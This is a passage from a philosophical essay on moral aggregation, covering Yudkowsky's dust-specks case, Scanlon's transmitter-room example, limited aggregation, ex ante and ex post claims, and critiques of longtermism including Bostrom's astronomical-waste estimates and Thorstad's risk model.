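Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that a ceiling captures the intuition behind choosing the specks. People who make that choice presumably think that no number of harms, each as bad as the first speck, could outweigh torture. With a ceiling, specks fail to outweigh torture only because later specks count for less. One commenter replied that every speck could be equally bad if the scale for totals were not linear, but conceded that this begins to resemble the view that torture is infinitely bad.

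Capping the total badness of dust specks does not affect the argument from astronomical stakes, which concerns deaths, and nobody regards death as trivial. A cap on the total badness of deaths would greatly weaken the argument, because the expected loss could no longer grow without limit with $N$, as $p \times N$ does. But anyone who accepts such a cap must also accept that a massacre matters less if enough people have already died elsewhere.

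### Giving up transitivity

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels draw a more radical conclusion from sequences like Yudkowsky's. They think that each step makes things worse but that the specks are still better than the torture, so "worse than" is not transitive. Temkin argues that different considerations matter in different comparisons. The number of victims matters when two harms are similar, but not when one is torture and the other a speck. If the relevant considerations change from one pair to the next, there is no particular reason to expect "worse than" to be transitive.

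This explains people's reactions better than any alternative. The standard objection is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has B. She pays a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. She now has B again and is three cents poorer. She could avoid this by refusing a trade because of what she has already traded, or because of what somebody will offer her next. Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to believe that whether to swap A for C should depend on how one got A.

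He also argues that intransitivity conflicts with the principle that improving some parts of a whole, without making any worse, improves the whole. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, then this principle makes A and B together better than B and C together, because A is better than B and B is better than C. But it also makes B and C together better than A and B together, because both pairs include B, and C is better than A. Each pair would then be better than the other.

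For the dust specks in particular, an argument by Theron Pummer seems more damaging than either of these. It compares each level of harm directly with the single torture instead of with the next level. Enough harms near the top of the sequence would together be worse than the torture, but no number of dust specks would be, so somewhere in between a tiny reduction in severity makes the difference between a harm that can outweigh the torture and one that can't. The argument doesn't use transitivity, so someone who gives up transitivity can accept that each step makes things worse but still faces the abrupt change.

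### Headaches, speed limits and tiny risks

Another argument starts from what people already accept. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) considers a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. He points out that, for a consequentialist, whether to kill depends on whether the world with the headaches is worse than the world with the death. Norcross thinks it could be if there were enough headaches, and he supports this with the example of speed limits.

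A lower national speed limit would save lives but make journeys a little longer. Few people think a government acts wrongly if it leaves the limit where it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lower limit would save 1,000 lives a year and add five minutes a day to 200 million people's journeys. Anyone who supports the higher limit then thinks that saving 200,000 people thirty hours a year each can outweigh a death. An hour's headache is presumably at least as bad as an hour in the car.

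Speed limits differ from the headache case because the drivers who bear the risk also get the shorter journeys, so each could accept the higher limit in her own interest. The person killed to cure other people's headaches gets nothing. Speed limits may show only that it is reasonable to accept a small risk for a small benefit to oneself.

Elliott Thornley, replying to Bentham's Bulldog, bases an argument on this disanalogy. Suppose the 3^^^3 people choose before knowing who the victim will be. Each can have a speck for certain or a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of fifty years of torture. That chance is so small that shutting your eyes for a moment to keep out the speck probably raises your risk of being kidnapped and tortured by more. It seems everyone should take the risk, and if everyone does, the result is about one torture and no specks. Philosophers disagree about whether the victim can still complain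 once she knows she is the one to be tortured.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a version without a veil of ignorance, based on an argument by Michael Huemer. It uses Rayo's number, which is finite but dwarfs even 3^^^3. It would be better to spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe than to have a 1 in Rayo's number chance of sparing one person torture. Events in remote galaxies that neither option affects shouldn't change that. So if Rayo's number of galaxies each faced the same choice, it would be better to prevent the stubbed toes in all of them. But that means preventing an immense number of stubbed toes instead of, on average, one torture. (The chance of at least one torture is about 63 percent, not quite the guarantee he describes, but ten times as many galaxies would raise it above 99.99 percent.)

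Raph objects that this argument confuses what to choose with what is good. Bentham's Bulldog replies that it can be framed as a comparison between lotteries, which can be better or worse like anything else. That seems right, and there are two main ways left to resist the argument.

Someone can accept a ceiling and say that distant stubbed toes do affect the value of preventing the ones on Earth. Alternatively, she can deny the starting point and hold that any chance of torture, however small, is worse than any number of minor pains. Dagher leans this way and says he would accept a slightly worse speck for certain to avoid the gamble. But on this view, eating ice cream is a mistake if it raises the chance of torture by one in a googolplex. A defender could answer that eating it might equally have a minuscule chance of leading to enormous joy. The two remote possibilities may well cancel out,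 but if they don't, whichever outweighs the other determines whether to eat the ice cream, and the pleasure of eating it never counts.

Yudkowsky borrows a similar observation from the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must give preventing harm to humans strict priority over obeying orders. Since there is always some tiny chance of harm, a robot that followed these priorities would never act as if orders mattered. Likewise, anyone who treats torture as worse than any number of lesser pains, and multiplies by probabilities, avoids adding up specks but lets tiny probabilities settle nearly everything. Pascal's mugger exploits the same difficulty.

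### One intuition against several principles

All these arguments conflict with the bare intuition that no number of dust specks could be as bad as fifty years of torture. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should distrust this intuition, partly because of scope insensitivity and partly because it concerns a single case. He argues that if our intuitions are right 90 percent of the time, a true principle that applies to 100 cases will still seem wrong in about ten of them, so a conflict with our intuition about one case is weak evidence against a principle.

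But a principle that covers many cases also has many chances to be wrong. Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure of each of the 1,000 steps from torture to specks. If her doubts about the steps were independent, she should be only about 37 percent sure that all the steps are correct. They are not independent, because every step seems right for the same reason, that a slight reduction in pain can't make up for a huge increase in the number of victims. She might therefore reasonably be much more than 37 percent confident. Still, near-certainty about each step does not automatically justify near-certainty about the conclusion.

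Even so, the case for the torture answer looks stronger than most people's first reaction suggests. It follows from premises that most people would accept, while every alternative has a consequence that few would accept on its own. A skeptic can reply that harms to different people should not be added, since nobody experiences more than one speck, and that we should instead compare what each person stands to lose, one against one. This reply doesn't entirely avoid the spectrum argument, because comparing 1,000 people with a million who suffer almost as badly still seems to require counting them.

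### Preferring the torture and inflicting it

Yudkowsky asked which outcome his readers would prefer. In *Feeling Moral*, his revision of the argument for a book, he replaced the torture with a shark attack and asked whether to prevent that or a googolplex of hiccups. A person who prevents the hiccups fails to rescue somebody, but she doesn't attack anyone.

The claim that it is permissible to torture a person to prevent the specks requires the additional premise that an act is permissible whenever its outcome is at least as good as the alternative. Norcross, as a consequentialist, accepts that premise, so he thinks preventing enough headaches would justify killing someone. An absolutist about torture can agree that 3^^^3 specks are worse than one torture and still refuse to torture anyone to prevent them.

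A threshold deontologist is in a more awkward position. If specks add up without limit, 3^^^3 of them exceed any threshold she is likely to name, and she would have to permit the torture. She can avoid this by counting only serious harms towards the threshold, which doesn't require her to limit how bad the specks are in total. That restriction seems natural for a rule about when we may harm people. But she still has to say which harms are serious enough to count, and the sequence from torture to specks is no more help with that than it was with the break.

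Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to treat the prohibition on torture as unconditional in public life, writing that the government would "drive a truck through" any legal loophole for it. He says this to help explain why people talk as though nothing could be traded against certain values, and he doesn't think it shows that torture is worse than any number of specks. It is a good reason for real institutions to refuse exceptions, but it doesn't apply to his original question, where the torture sets no precedent.

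## One man's pain or a match on television: limits on adding up small claims

Someone can accept that enough dust specks would be worse than fifty years of torture and still think that we ought to prevent the torture, because which outcome is worse and whom we ought to help may be separate questions. On one popular view, whom we ought to help depends on how strongly each person could object to being passed over, and a person with a speck in her eye could object only weakly.

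T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Heavy equipment has collapsed onto a man called Jones in a television station's transmitter room. It has trapped his arm and crushed his hand, and it keeps giving him agonising electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to go off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with a huge audience. The match has another hour to run, and his hand will not get worse if he waits. Should the station free him now or wait until the match ends?

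Scanlon thinks the station should interrupt the match to rescue Jones, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, joked during that summer's tournament that some Harvard philosophers might act now, but that the case fails as an appeal to commonly held convictions. For a strict consequentialist, the answer depends on the size of the audience. If an hour of shocks is as bad as five million interrupted matches, and these harms simply add up, the station should leave Jones where he is once more than five million people are watching.

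### Comparing complaints one at a time

Scanlon's theory, contractualism, holds that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes two limits on reasonable objections. People can object only to what a principle would do to them personally, not to its effect on total well-being. We also have to compare their complaints one at a time. Jones would suffer an hour of agony, while each viewer would miss fifteen minutes of football, so his complaint is stronger than any viewer's, however many people are watching.

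One reason to compare complaints this way is that no single person misses five million matches. Frances Kamm, another leading critic of simple addition, adds that weighing trivial harms against a grave one disrespects the person who faces the grave harm, because this fails to take seriously what he stands to lose.

Comparing one choice at a time can give strange results when the choice recurs. Suppose a million people will each be trapped in the transmitter room once, and every rescue interrupts television for all the others. A policy of immediate rescue would spare each person up to an hour of shocks but make each miss about 28 years of television. Everyone might reasonably prefer a policy of waiting until the match ends. A contractualist can agree, because each person has a strong complaint against immediate rescue as a policy. But she would still favour freeing whoever is trapped in each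 separate case, so her verdicts on the separate cases conflict with her verdict on the policy. This matters for large risks, because people reduce them mostly through many small acts.

### Five lives against one

Complaints of equal strength raise a different problem. In a 1977 paper on whether the numbers should count, John Taurek imagines six people who will die without a drug. David needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth of it each. According to Marina Moreno's discussion of the case in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), Taurek asks for whom it would be better if the five survived. It would be better for each of the five and worse for David, but there is nobody for whom it would be better simply that five people survive rather than one. He concludes that the numbers don't count. Weyma Lübbe, a German philosopher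 who agrees, would toss a coin between David and the five to give all six an even chance.

This view has some support in practice. Moreno points out that the bodies that allocate donor organs in the United States and much of Europe don't turn away a patient who needs two organs on the grounds that they could save two other people. But the view is hard to believe when the numbers are large, since a coin toss between one person and a million gives the million the same chance of rescue as the one. Scanlon and Kamm both think we can justify saving the greater number without adding up complaints. In one version of their argument, David's claim balances the claim of one of the five, so tossing a coin would give the other four no influence on the decision.

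Their argument works only when the claims are equal. Many people believe we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, and the argument can't explain why. Many of them also believe that no number of very minor harms could justify letting someone die. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends Aggregate Relevant Claims, a principle that fits both beliefs. This version of limited aggregation adds up only the claims that are strong enough relative to those they compete with.

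| Choice | Adding everything up | Comparing one at a time | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death or five deaths | Prevent the five | Toss a coin (Taurek) or prevent the five (Scanlon) | Prevent the five |
| One death or a great many people permanently bedridden | Help the many | Save the one | Help the many |
| One death or a great many headaches | Cure the headaches, if there are enough | Save the one | Save the one |
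| Jones's shocks or the match | Wait, if enough people are watching | Free Jones | Free Jones |

Voorhoeve's test for relevance starts from how much we may favour ourselves. Most people think I may refuse to save a stranger's life if it would leave me bedridden for good, but not if it would give me a headache. Someone who would have to accept the headache to save the stranger can't then ask a rescuer to cure the headache and let the stranger die. Her claim is irrelevant, and so are a million others like it. A later paper, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015), applies a similar idea to public spending on health and reports a survey in which a substantial majority shared the intuitions behind limited aggregation. The survey is better evidence of what people commonly believe than Scanlon's football match.

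### When one more claim changes the verdict

Limited aggregation has trouble when a choice involves claims of three different strengths. Patrick Tomlin raised the best-known version of the problem in 2017. Suppose that a death counts for 100, a lost leg for 20 and a lost finger for 5, and that we ignore any claim less than a tenth as strong as the strongest one present. We can save ten people's legs, worth 200, or fifty people's fingers, worth 250. Losing a finger is a quarter as bad as losing a leg, so the fingers count and we should save the fingers.

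Suppose that a dying woman joins the fifty, and that saving their fingers would also save her life. This ought to strengthen the case for helping the group. But under the rule, fingers don't count beside a death, so the group's total falls from 250 to 100 and we should save the ten legs instead.

We could avoid this by comparing each claim only with the strongest claim on the other side. We would then compare the fifty fingers with legs, not with the death, so they would still count. But if someone who might lose a finger joined the ten, we would compare her claim with the death, and it would count for nothing. Two people facing the same injury would be treated differently because they are in different groups.

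Aart van Gils and Tomlin later proposed a way to rescue the view. Roughly, we match claims against each other in turn, starting with the strongest. Five of the legs balance the death. The other five, worth 100, are then matched against fifty fingers worth 250, so the group with the dying woman wins. A finger added to either side would count in this last comparison. The proposal handles the example well, but in more complicated cases the result can depend on which claims we match first.

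Joe Horton raises a related problem that matching doesn't solve. Suppose the death, the ten legs and the fifty fingers belong to three separate groups, and we can help only one. If we compare the groups in pairs, we should save the legs over the life, the fingers over the legs, and the life over the fingers. Whichever group we help, there is another we should have helped instead. A defender can say that the fingers don't count whenever we could save a life instead, so we should save the legs. But if the dying person then recovers by herself, we should switch from the legs to the fingers, even though nothing about either has changed.

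I think a defender of limited aggregation can accept this more easily than it first appears. Whether I may insist on keeping my finger plausibly depends on what else the rescuer could be doing. The spectrum argument from torture to specks is also somewhat weaker here, because it assumes that "worse than" is transitive, and "we ought to help these people instead of those" may not be. Still, the defender gives up a great deal of simplicity to keep her verdict about Jones.

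### Claims before and after the outcome is known

Jones is certainly in pain, but reducing the risk of extinction helps people only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. We therefore need to know how strong a person's claim to a small chance of rescue is. We can measure her claim ex ante, by the harm she can expect before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by the harm that somebody actually suffers.

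Curran illustrates the difference with a disease that will kill exactly one of a million people, though nobody can tell who. A pill would remove the risk but make everyone nauseous, and for each person the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Ex ante, all million therefore have a claim against the pill. Ex post, one person's death is weighed against a million people's nausea, so limited aggregation favours the pill.

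The ex post reading seems right about the pill, but in other cases it ignores an important difference in how risk is distributed. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) adapts an example from Johann Frick in which a million children will die unless they all get one of two vaccines. The first fails in 1 percent of children at random. The second always works against the disease but kills the 10,000 children whom doctors have identified as carriers of a certain gene. Ex post, each vaccine leaves 10,000 children dead, so they are equally bad. Ex ante, the first exposes every child to a 1 percent risk of death, while the second is certain to kill 10,000 identifiable children, and most people would choose the first.

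The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about extinction. Suppose the same money could either save one patient for certain or lower the probability of extinction by one in a trillion, and that $10^{15}$ people will live if humanity survives. Assume also that merely possible people have claims, which is a separate dispute.

Ex ante, each future person gains a $10^{-12}$ chance of a life. At roughly one road death per 100 million miles, that is about the risk of dying while driving six inches. Nobody could refuse to run such a risk to save a stranger, so by Voorhoeve's test none of these claims counts against the patient's, and we should save the patient. Raising the number of future people to $10^{50}$ would change nothing, because it would only add claims of the same size. Unlike a threshold, this reply holds however large $N$ is.

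Ex post, we look at what people lose if the catastrophe happens. Each of the $10^{15}$ people loses a whole life, as much as the patient would lose, so their claims count. Adding them up and multiplying by the probability gives 1,000 expected lives, as before. These outweigh the patient's one life, so the argument from astronomical stakes succeeds. The two calculations differ only in whether we multiply each claim by its probability before or after deciding whether it counts.

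The ex ante reading protects an identified victim much better than an unidentified one. If reducing the risk required the death of somebody drawn by lot from 8 billion people, each person's claim against the act would be $1.25 \times 10^{-10}$ of a life, only 125 times as strong as each future person's claim in favour. The act would look much easier to justify, although somebody would certainly die. After the draw, the victim has a full claim, so the verdict depends on whether we judge the act before or after it.

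### Either everyone dies or nobody does

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that the ex post reading blocks the argument too. Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, and funding the research would halve that risk, to five in ten million. In expectation, this would save 50 people instead of ten.

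Ex ante, each citizen has a claim to have her risk of death reduced by five in ten million. Curran compares this with the case of Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but he plainly has to cross. By the same standard, the citizens' claims are irrelevant when weighed against those of the ten.

More surprisingly, Curran argues that the citizens' claims are too weak to count ex post. If their risks were independent, as with a disease that strikes people separately, Arthur could expect close to 50 more deaths if he treated the patients. He could then tell the ten that others would die if he helped them. But the catastrophe would kill either all 100 million citizens or nobody, and Arthur is almost certain that nobody would die as a result of his treating the patients. He therefore can't offer the ten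 that justification. Curran concludes that we should discount each citizen's claim to five ten-millionths of a life before asking whether it counts.

Moreno brings out the same contrast with a ship and a disease. A thousand people are on a ship that may sink, and we can lower the chance of its sinking by 0.001. Another thousand are ill, and we can lower each one's chance of dying by 0.001, independently of the others. Each act saves one person in expectation. But the chance that it saves at least one person is 0.1 percent for the ship and

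$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63 \text{ percent}$$

for the disease. Someone who refuses to add up claims can still care whether she will satisfy any strong claim at all, so she has a reason to prefer helping the sick. Extinction is like the ship, because it prevents the existence of all future people together.

Curran considers an objection from Kacper Kowalczyk, who asks why we can't first decide which claims count and then discount them, as in the calculation that gave 1,000. She answers with the example of a new flight path over a remote island, which would save many passengers time but impose a minute risk that a plane will fall on the island's only inhabitant. If we compare an undiscounted death with a slightly longer flight, the passengers' claims never count, so we could never approve the route. Practically everything we do imposes some tiny risk of death on somebody, so deciding this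 way would be unworkable.

This is a good reason to reject Kowalczyk's order as a general rule, but it doesn't show that we must always discount first. We could count a claim if it is strong enough either before or after discounting. The passengers' claims would then count, because their lost time is large compared with a minute risk of death, and so would the citizens', because a death is comparable to a death. Curran could fairly reply that this rule has no rationale. Harry must cross the road even though he would lose as much as the child if a car hit him, which suggests that whether he may complain depends on the size of the risk.

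She also says her argument depends on how much we can change the probability of the catastrophe, not on the catastrophe being unlikely. She thinks we can rarely change the far future with any confidence. But if we could lower the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 5, each future person would gain five percentage points, and Harry could probably refuse a risk of that size. Moreno's view is similar. She notes that refusing to add up claims doesn't automatically favour the present, because the worst-off person who will ever live is probably still to come. But she thinks the chance of helping such a person in the far future is usually too small, and tentatively recommends focusing on the near to medium term, along with any extinction risks we can reduce substantially.

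### High stakes made of small claims

Heikkinen directs a broader version of the challenge at Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend strong longtermism. They argue that the best option is usually the one with the best effects on the far future, and that we usually ought to choose it. To get from the first claim to the second, they rely on the idea that high enough stakes override the ordinary limits on promoting the good. Heikkinen replies that it matters how those stakes are divided among people. The idea is plausible when we lie to save ten people from a murderer, or even kill one person to save thousands, because each person we save stands to lose at least as much as the person we wrong. It is much less plausible when we let someone die so that nobody in the history of the universe ever breaks a nail.

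Limits on aggregation can conflict with longtermism in more than one way. In one of Heikkinen's examples, a million dollars can either save one life or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over hundreds of years. In another, the same sum can either substantially benefit about a thousand very poor households or buy a tiny chance of a large benefit for an enormous number of future people. A view that limits aggregation favours saving the life in the first case, and its ex ante version also favours the poor households in the second. Reducing extinction risk most resembles the second case. Heikkinen thinks it may also resemble the first, because coming into existence may benefit a person less than escaping extreme poverty would.

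Greaves and MacAskill object that views like these would excuse us from voting, cutting our carbon emissions or fighting in a just war, since each of those acts gives any one person only a tiny expected benefit. Heikkinen answers that small benefits still count when they compete with other small ones, so limited aggregation rules out voting only if you would have to leave someone to die to do it.

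Longtermists can also say only that reducing extinction risk is best, not that we ought to do it. That weaker view would still matter to many effective altruists. But if a dying patient's claim is decisive, then neglecting her to do more good is wrong, not merely optional. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists should argue against limits on aggregation rather than try to accommodate them.

### Volcanoes and drinking water

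The most obvious objection to these limits is that governments also spread small benefits over many people. Curran raises this problem for her own argument. In her example, a volcano above a city of 10 million has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing everyone. An engineering project would make the residents safe, but the same money would save a patient called Donald, who will otherwise die. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but the residents' claims look too weak to compete with Donald's, whether assessed ex ante or ex post. Curran admits that this implication is hard to accept.

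Her main reply is to assess the whole programme of protection against disasters instead of one project. Any single project will probably save nobody, but a large enough programme will almost certainly save someone, which gives the government an ex post justification. She doesn't think this helps longtermists, because their interventions change the probabilities so little that no feasible number of them would make success likely. If each act lowered the risk by one in a trillion, it would take about 10 billion acts to lower it by one percentage point.

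She admits that the reply has problems. A programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a claim discounted by 30 percent is weaker than Donald's, so pairwise comparison still favours him. (Limited aggregation can handle this, since a claim to a 70 percent chance of being saved is surely relevant to a claim to being saved for certain.) A useless project could also pass if it were grouped into a programme that the other projects already justify.

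Curran therefore offers a second defence, based on why the chance of success is low. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in an earthquake. The uncertainty is about whether an earthquake will happen, and one is more likely over a longer period. If the volcano's 0.05 percent is an annual risk, the chance of an eruption is about 39 percent over a thousand years. This helps the ex ante view too, although Curran doesn't make the point. Somebody who lives in the city for 80 years would gain almost four percentage points, perhaps enough to make her claim relevant to Donald's.

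Some safety measures do less well. The lower of the two risks in the drinking-water survey is 0.004 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Removing it would reduce a person's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points over 80 years, and in a city of 10 million it would prevent 40 deaths every year. But Harry would surely have to accept a risk of one in 3,000 to save the choking child, so on an ex ante view that uses Voorhoeve's test, the city should save one patient instead of treating the water, which is very hard to accept.

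A defender of the ex ante view can argue that before any of the residents fell ill, all of them, including the future patient, would have wanted the treated water. Moreno argues that even people who reject aggregation altogether can accept such policies. In Taurek's case, if all six had an equal chance of being the one who needs the whole supply, a policy of saving the five would give each a 5 in 6 chance of survival, while a coin toss would give each only 1 in 2. She denies that the argument extends to the far future, because people alive now know they would be the ones to lose out, so there is no earlier moment at which they and their distant descendants could all have gained from the policy.

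This is probably the best way to separate safe drinking water from longtermism, but it leaves out anyone who never stood to benefit. A patient who lives in another city, as Donald does, had no reason to agree to treat the water, so the ex ante view seems to require letting 40 people die every year to save him.

Frick avoids such results by making the strongest individual claim only one consideration among several. Heikkinen accepts that expected totals must count for something, because giving identified people absolute priority would mean sacrificing any number of unidentified lives to save one identified person. Heikkinen therefore has to stipulate that the gamble on the far future is better in expectation, but not overwhelmingly so. According to the argument from astronomical stakes, it is overwhelmingly better. If 5,000 expected lives in the city below the volcano can outweigh Donald's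 claim, the 1,000 in the extinction example may not outweigh it, but with ten times as many future people there would be 10,000 expected lives. Someone who protects the city on these grounds needs a further reason to treat extinction differently, such as doubt about whether people who may never exist have claims, or about whether such tiny probabilities should count in full.

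## Bostrom's count of the lives lost if humanity ends

The examples so far have used $10^{15}$ future people as a round figure for $N$. Nick Bostrom's own estimates range from $10^{16}$ to $10^{52}$. They grew out of a slightly different question. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much good humanity loses for every second it delays settling space.

### Lives lost to a second of delay

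Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about $10^{13}$ stars. By one estimate, an advanced civilisation could build computers around a star and run $10^{42}$ operations per second on its energy. A human brain performs roughly $10^{17}$ operations per second or fewer. If computers can simulate minds whose experiences are like ours, the supercluster could therefore run

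$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay costs $10^{38}$ lives. A century lasts about $3.2 \times 10^9$ seconds, so a second of delay costs about $3 \times 10^{28}$ lives. Bostrom rounds this to $10^{29}$ and later writes "more than" $10^{29}$, which overstates his own result about threefold.

He also gives a figure for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ of them. Each second of delay would then lose about $3 \times 10^{13}$ lives, so Bostrom's "over ten trillion" is correct.

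A factor of three hardly matters at this scale, and Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter. His argument depends more on how he values these lives. He assumes that they would be worth living, that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are also happy, and that welfare counts no less because it comes later. He thinks the conclusion survives if we relax the last two assumptions somewhat, as long as a significant part of what is good is still additive.

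### Why safety matters more than speed

All this might suggest that a utilitarian should hurry technology along. Bostrom concludes that she should make it safer, even if that slows it down. Suppose humanity has a probability $P$ of surviving to settle the stars and could then use them for $T$ years, with the same amount of good in each year. A delay of $d$ years that raises $P$ by one percentage point breaks even when

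$$(P + 0.01)(T - d) = PT, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{0.01\,T}{P + 0.01}.$$

Galaxies last for billions of years. If $T$ is only one billion years and $P$ is 0.8, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 12 million years. Since $P + 0.01$ can't exceed 1, the longest acceptable delay is always at least 10 million years, which agrees with Bostrom's "over 10 million years". Realistically, we could cause delays of years or decades. A ten-year delay would use up about a hundred-millionth of the available time, so it would be worth accepting to cut the risk by roughly one millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom writes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

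### From Earth alone to the accessible universe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) applies similar calculations to extinction itself. He quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end human history.

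Bostrom's lowest estimate assumes that a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That is $10^{18}$ years of life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. With 8 billion people alive today, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion. The second would also kill the remaining 80 million and, on this estimate, prevent $10^{16}$ future lives, more than a million times as many as the first war would end.

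His other estimates cover the part of the universe our descendants could reach. He puts its capacity at $10^{34}$ years of biological human life, or $10^{54}$ years of simulated life, which is $10^{52}$ lives of ordinary length. The cosmological figures in his notes imply about $3 \times 10^{19}$ stars of the Sun's mass. Powering computers for 5 billion years, at the same rates as in 2003, those stars would support about $1.5 \times 10^{54}$ years of life, so the printed figure holds up. (The $10^{71}$ computer operations that he gives as an equivalent should be about $3 \times 10^{78}$, because he seems to have left out the number of seconds in a year.)

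He then converts tiny reductions in risk into present lives:

| Claim | Multiplication | Result | Printed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut risk by one millionth of a percentage point, with $10^{16}$ lives at stake | $10^{-8} \times 10^{16}$ | $10^8$ lives | A hundred times a million lives, or $10^8$ |
| Cut risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, with a 1 percent chance that $10^{52}$ is right | $10^{-20} \times 0.01 \times 10^{52}$ | $10^{30}$ lives | A hundred billion times a billion lives, or $10^{20}$ |

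The second printed result is too small by a factor of ten billion. Correcting it makes Bostrom's case stronger in theory but probably no more persuasive, as we would expect from the bird survey.

### Present harms as rounding errors

A strict consequentialist who accepts the $10^{16}$ estimate should be willing to kill one person for any cut in extinction risk greater than $10^{-16}$, and a billion people for any cut greater than $10^{-7}$, or one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. If she accepts $10^{52}$, a cut of $10^{-43}$ balances the billion deaths, so harms to people alive now become negligible in her calculation.

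Bostrom writes only about benefits. He says one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than any "ordinary" good, such as saving a billion lives. But for a strict consequentialist, the same arithmetic applies to harms.

Bostrom adds that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for how it raised or lowered existential risk than for the lives themselves. The same should be true of killing. A massacre might start a war or destroy the international trust that people need to manage dangerous technologies, and a strict consequentialist would count these effects heavily. He also warns that people could use speculative risks to rationalise aggression or restrictions on civil liberties, which could easily increase existential risk. So a strict consequentialist can't treat these numbers as a general licence to kill. Her critics may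 be more troubled that she would reject most killings because of their side effects and give the victims' own deaths almost no weight.

Bostrom addresses his 2003 conclusion to standard utilitarians and treats person-affecting views separately. On those views, extinction might mainly mean the loss of about 40 years from each of the 6 billion lives then under way, a huge disaster but one comparable to world poverty or disease. He thinks the stakes could become astronomical again if people alive now had some chance of living long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Mixed views add non-utilitarian elements, such as a constraint on killing, and he says that whether his conclusion follows on these views depends on what they add.

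In 2013 Bostrom proposed maxipok, a rule to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He intended it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he said that there are other moral ends. He also suggested that people who reject utilitarianism could want to prevent extinction out of loyalty to the shared human project or duty to their ancestors. Neither motive depends on the number of future people, so neither implies that a minute reduction in risk is worth as much as saving millions of lives.

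Even people who would add up future lives can disagree about the size of $N$. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called it "complete guesswork and speculation" in a 2014 conversation with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky about existential risk. He also questioned whether creating a life is as good as saving one. Yudkowsky agreed that creating a life is less good, but thought the difference was less than a factor of ten, which matters little when $N$ is $10^{16}$. $N$ could shrink much more if we account for how long humanity is likely to survive after any particular danger has passed.

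### Thorstad's simple model

A civilisation that survives this century could still die out in the next. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this possibility greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction now. He doesn't dispute that future lives count or that we should maximise expected value.

He starts with a simple model due to Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value $v$, and each carries the same probability $r$ of extinction. Humanity survives $i$ centuries with probability $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the future is

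$$v \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} (1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent. Several well-known estimates for this century are close to 20 percent. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19 percent for extinction.

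Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, without affecting later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Survival is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $v(1-r)/r$ for everything afterwards, or $v/r$ in total. The gain is therefore

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The level of risk cancels out, so halving it from 20 percent to 10 is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 percent to 1. In the more dangerous world, halving the risk adds more to the chance of survival, but the expected future is shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only $v$, the value of one extra century.

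This makes a large difference to the killing that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Suppose that each century contains 10 billion lives and that $r$ is 20 percent. The killing then saves

$$10^{-12} \times \frac{10^{10}}{0.2} = 0.05$$

lives in expectation, instead of the 1,000 it saved when $N$ was $10^{15}$, and a strict consequentialist would refuse to do it. She would still kill one person to lower the risk by more than one in 50 billion, so the model doesn't protect the victim from her in general. It gives more help to the threshold deontologist. If her threshold is a million lives, she can now refuse to kill for any reduction smaller than about one in 50,000. With $N$ at $10^{16}$, a reduction of one in 10 billion would have been enough to reach the same threshold.

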